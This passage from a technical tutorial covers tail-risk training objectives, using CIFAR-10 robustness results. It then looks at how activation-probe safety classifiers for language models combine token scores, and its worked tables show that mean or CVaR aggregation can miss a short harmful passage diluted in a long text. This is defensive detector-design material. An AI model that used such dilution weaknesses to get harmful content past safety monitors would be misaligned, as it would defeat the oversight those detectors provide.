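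As with partial AUC, the collapse theorem does not apply when each image has its own tail. Suppose classifier A is wrong on 10% of the changed versions of every image, and classifier B is wrong on all changed versions of 15% of the images and on none of the rest. A has the lower average error rate. But at α = 5%, with the 0/1 loss, CVaR is 1 on every image for A and on only 15% of them for B, so B does better on this objective.

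Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in each colour value. The last column of the table gives the share of test images that the classifier gets right under at least 99% of random changes.

| Training | Unchanged images | Random changes, average | Changes found by an attack | Right under 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
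| ERM | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| ERM on randomly altered images | 94.2% | 91.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
| Tilted ERM | 93.2% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 76.5% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial training (DALE) | 84.8% | 84.7% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Compared with ERM, the method gains 9.4 points in the last column, which measures the tail, and 2.5 points in average accuracy under random changes, but loses 0.6 points on unchanged images. Its lead over the best adversarially trained classifier is 5.7 points, slightly less than the paper's "more than six". The lead is much smaller on the two other data sets, at 1.8 points over the best baseline on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 0.2 on MNIST.

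One baseline, ERM on randomly altered images, looks weak. It trains on the same kind of changes as the test, yet it did no better under them than plain ERM. It also corresponds to the new method with α = 1, and the new method was 2.6 points more accurate on random changes. Some of that gain may therefore come from showing the network many changes to each image at every step rather than from emphasizing the tail. Otherwise the tuning was fairly even, since Robey and colleagues used cross-validation to choose both α and the tilt strength in tilted ERM, which uses log-sum-exp in place of CVaR.

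The method offers no protection against an attacker who searches for a harmful change. Its accuracy under attack was 0.7%, below even that of ERM. Their theory for a simple case explains how this can go together with 88.6% in the last column. For two bell-shaped classes in d dimensions and a linear classifier, with changes of length at most r, being right under all but a fraction α of changes requires a safety margin of about

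r · z/√d,

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 0.01, z is 2.33, and a CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 colour values, so the margin is 4% of r. Protection against every change requires a margin of r. In high dimensions, almost every random change is nearly at right angles to the one direction that matters, and an attacker simply picks that direction.

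The method therefore suits detectors that face noise nobody controls, such as compression or poor lighting, if the random changes used in training resemble that noise. Even an attacker limited to random changes would have a 63% chance of hitting the bad 1% of them at least once in 100 attempts.

### Many tokens, one verdict

Detectors that read a language model's activations have a different kind of tail, made up of the highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. A probe scores each token, and the detector must combine these scores into one verdict. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares ways of combining them, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a softmax-weighted loss, a smooth substitute for the maximum over tokens.

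Softmax weights are proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score. They work like the weights in tilted ERM, with T in the role of ν, so a small T puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token. Suppose a harmful passage of ten tokens scores 4 on each of them, every other token scores −4, and a text counts as harmful if its overall score is above zero:

| Rule | Overall score, 200 tokens | Overall score, 2,000 tokens |
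|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.60 | −3.96 |
| Mean of the top 5% (CVaR of the scores) | 4.00 | −3.20 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, T = 1 | 3.95 | 3.50 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The mean misses the passage in both texts. CVaR finds it in the short text but not in the long one, because its 5% tail covers 100 of the long text's 2,000 tokens, and only ten of those are harmful. The softmax has no fixed tail fraction, so its score falls only slowly as the text gets longer.

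The softmax also does not cap the weight of a single token, so it is prone to false alarms. A harmless text of 200 tokens with one stray score of 4 has the same proportion of high scores as the longer harmful text, so each rule gives the two texts the same overall score. A detector could separate them by first averaging over ten neighbouring tokens. The highest average would be 4 in the harmful text, if its high-scoring tokens are consecutive, and −3.2 in the harmless one.

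In training, the softmax can weight the token losses instead of the scores. Let every token inherit the label of its text, and let ℓ be its cross-entropy. The loss of the text is then the sum of the token losses, each multiplied by its softmax weight. For the 200-token texts:

| Loss of the text | Harmful text | Harmless text with one stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | 3.82 | 0.04 |
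| CVaR over tokens, α = 5% | 4.02 | 0.42 |
| Softmax-weighted, T = 1 | 0.04 | 3.77 |

CVaR emphasizes the tokens with the highest losses, whereas these softmax weights emphasize the tokens with the highest scores. These are the same tokens in a harmless text, but in a harmful text the highest losses fall on the lowest-scoring tokens, which are the ordinary words around the harmful passage. CVaR would train the probe to flag those words too, while the softmax-weighted loss is close to zero once the probe gives the passage high scores. The softmax-weighted loss therefore acts as a tail objective on harmless texts and a best-case objective on harmful ones, which is appropriate when one bad passage makes a text harmful.

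This difference also affects the gradient. Smoothed CVaR weights maximise a penalised loss, so a program should treat them as constants when computing the gradient. That reasoning does not apply to the softmax weights here, which depend on the scores and do not maximise the loss. In the example, holding them constant makes training raise the scores of the ordinary words in the harmful text. Differentiating through them makes training lower those scores, as it should, but also raises the scores of the ordinary words in the harmless text, because that takes weight away from the stray token.
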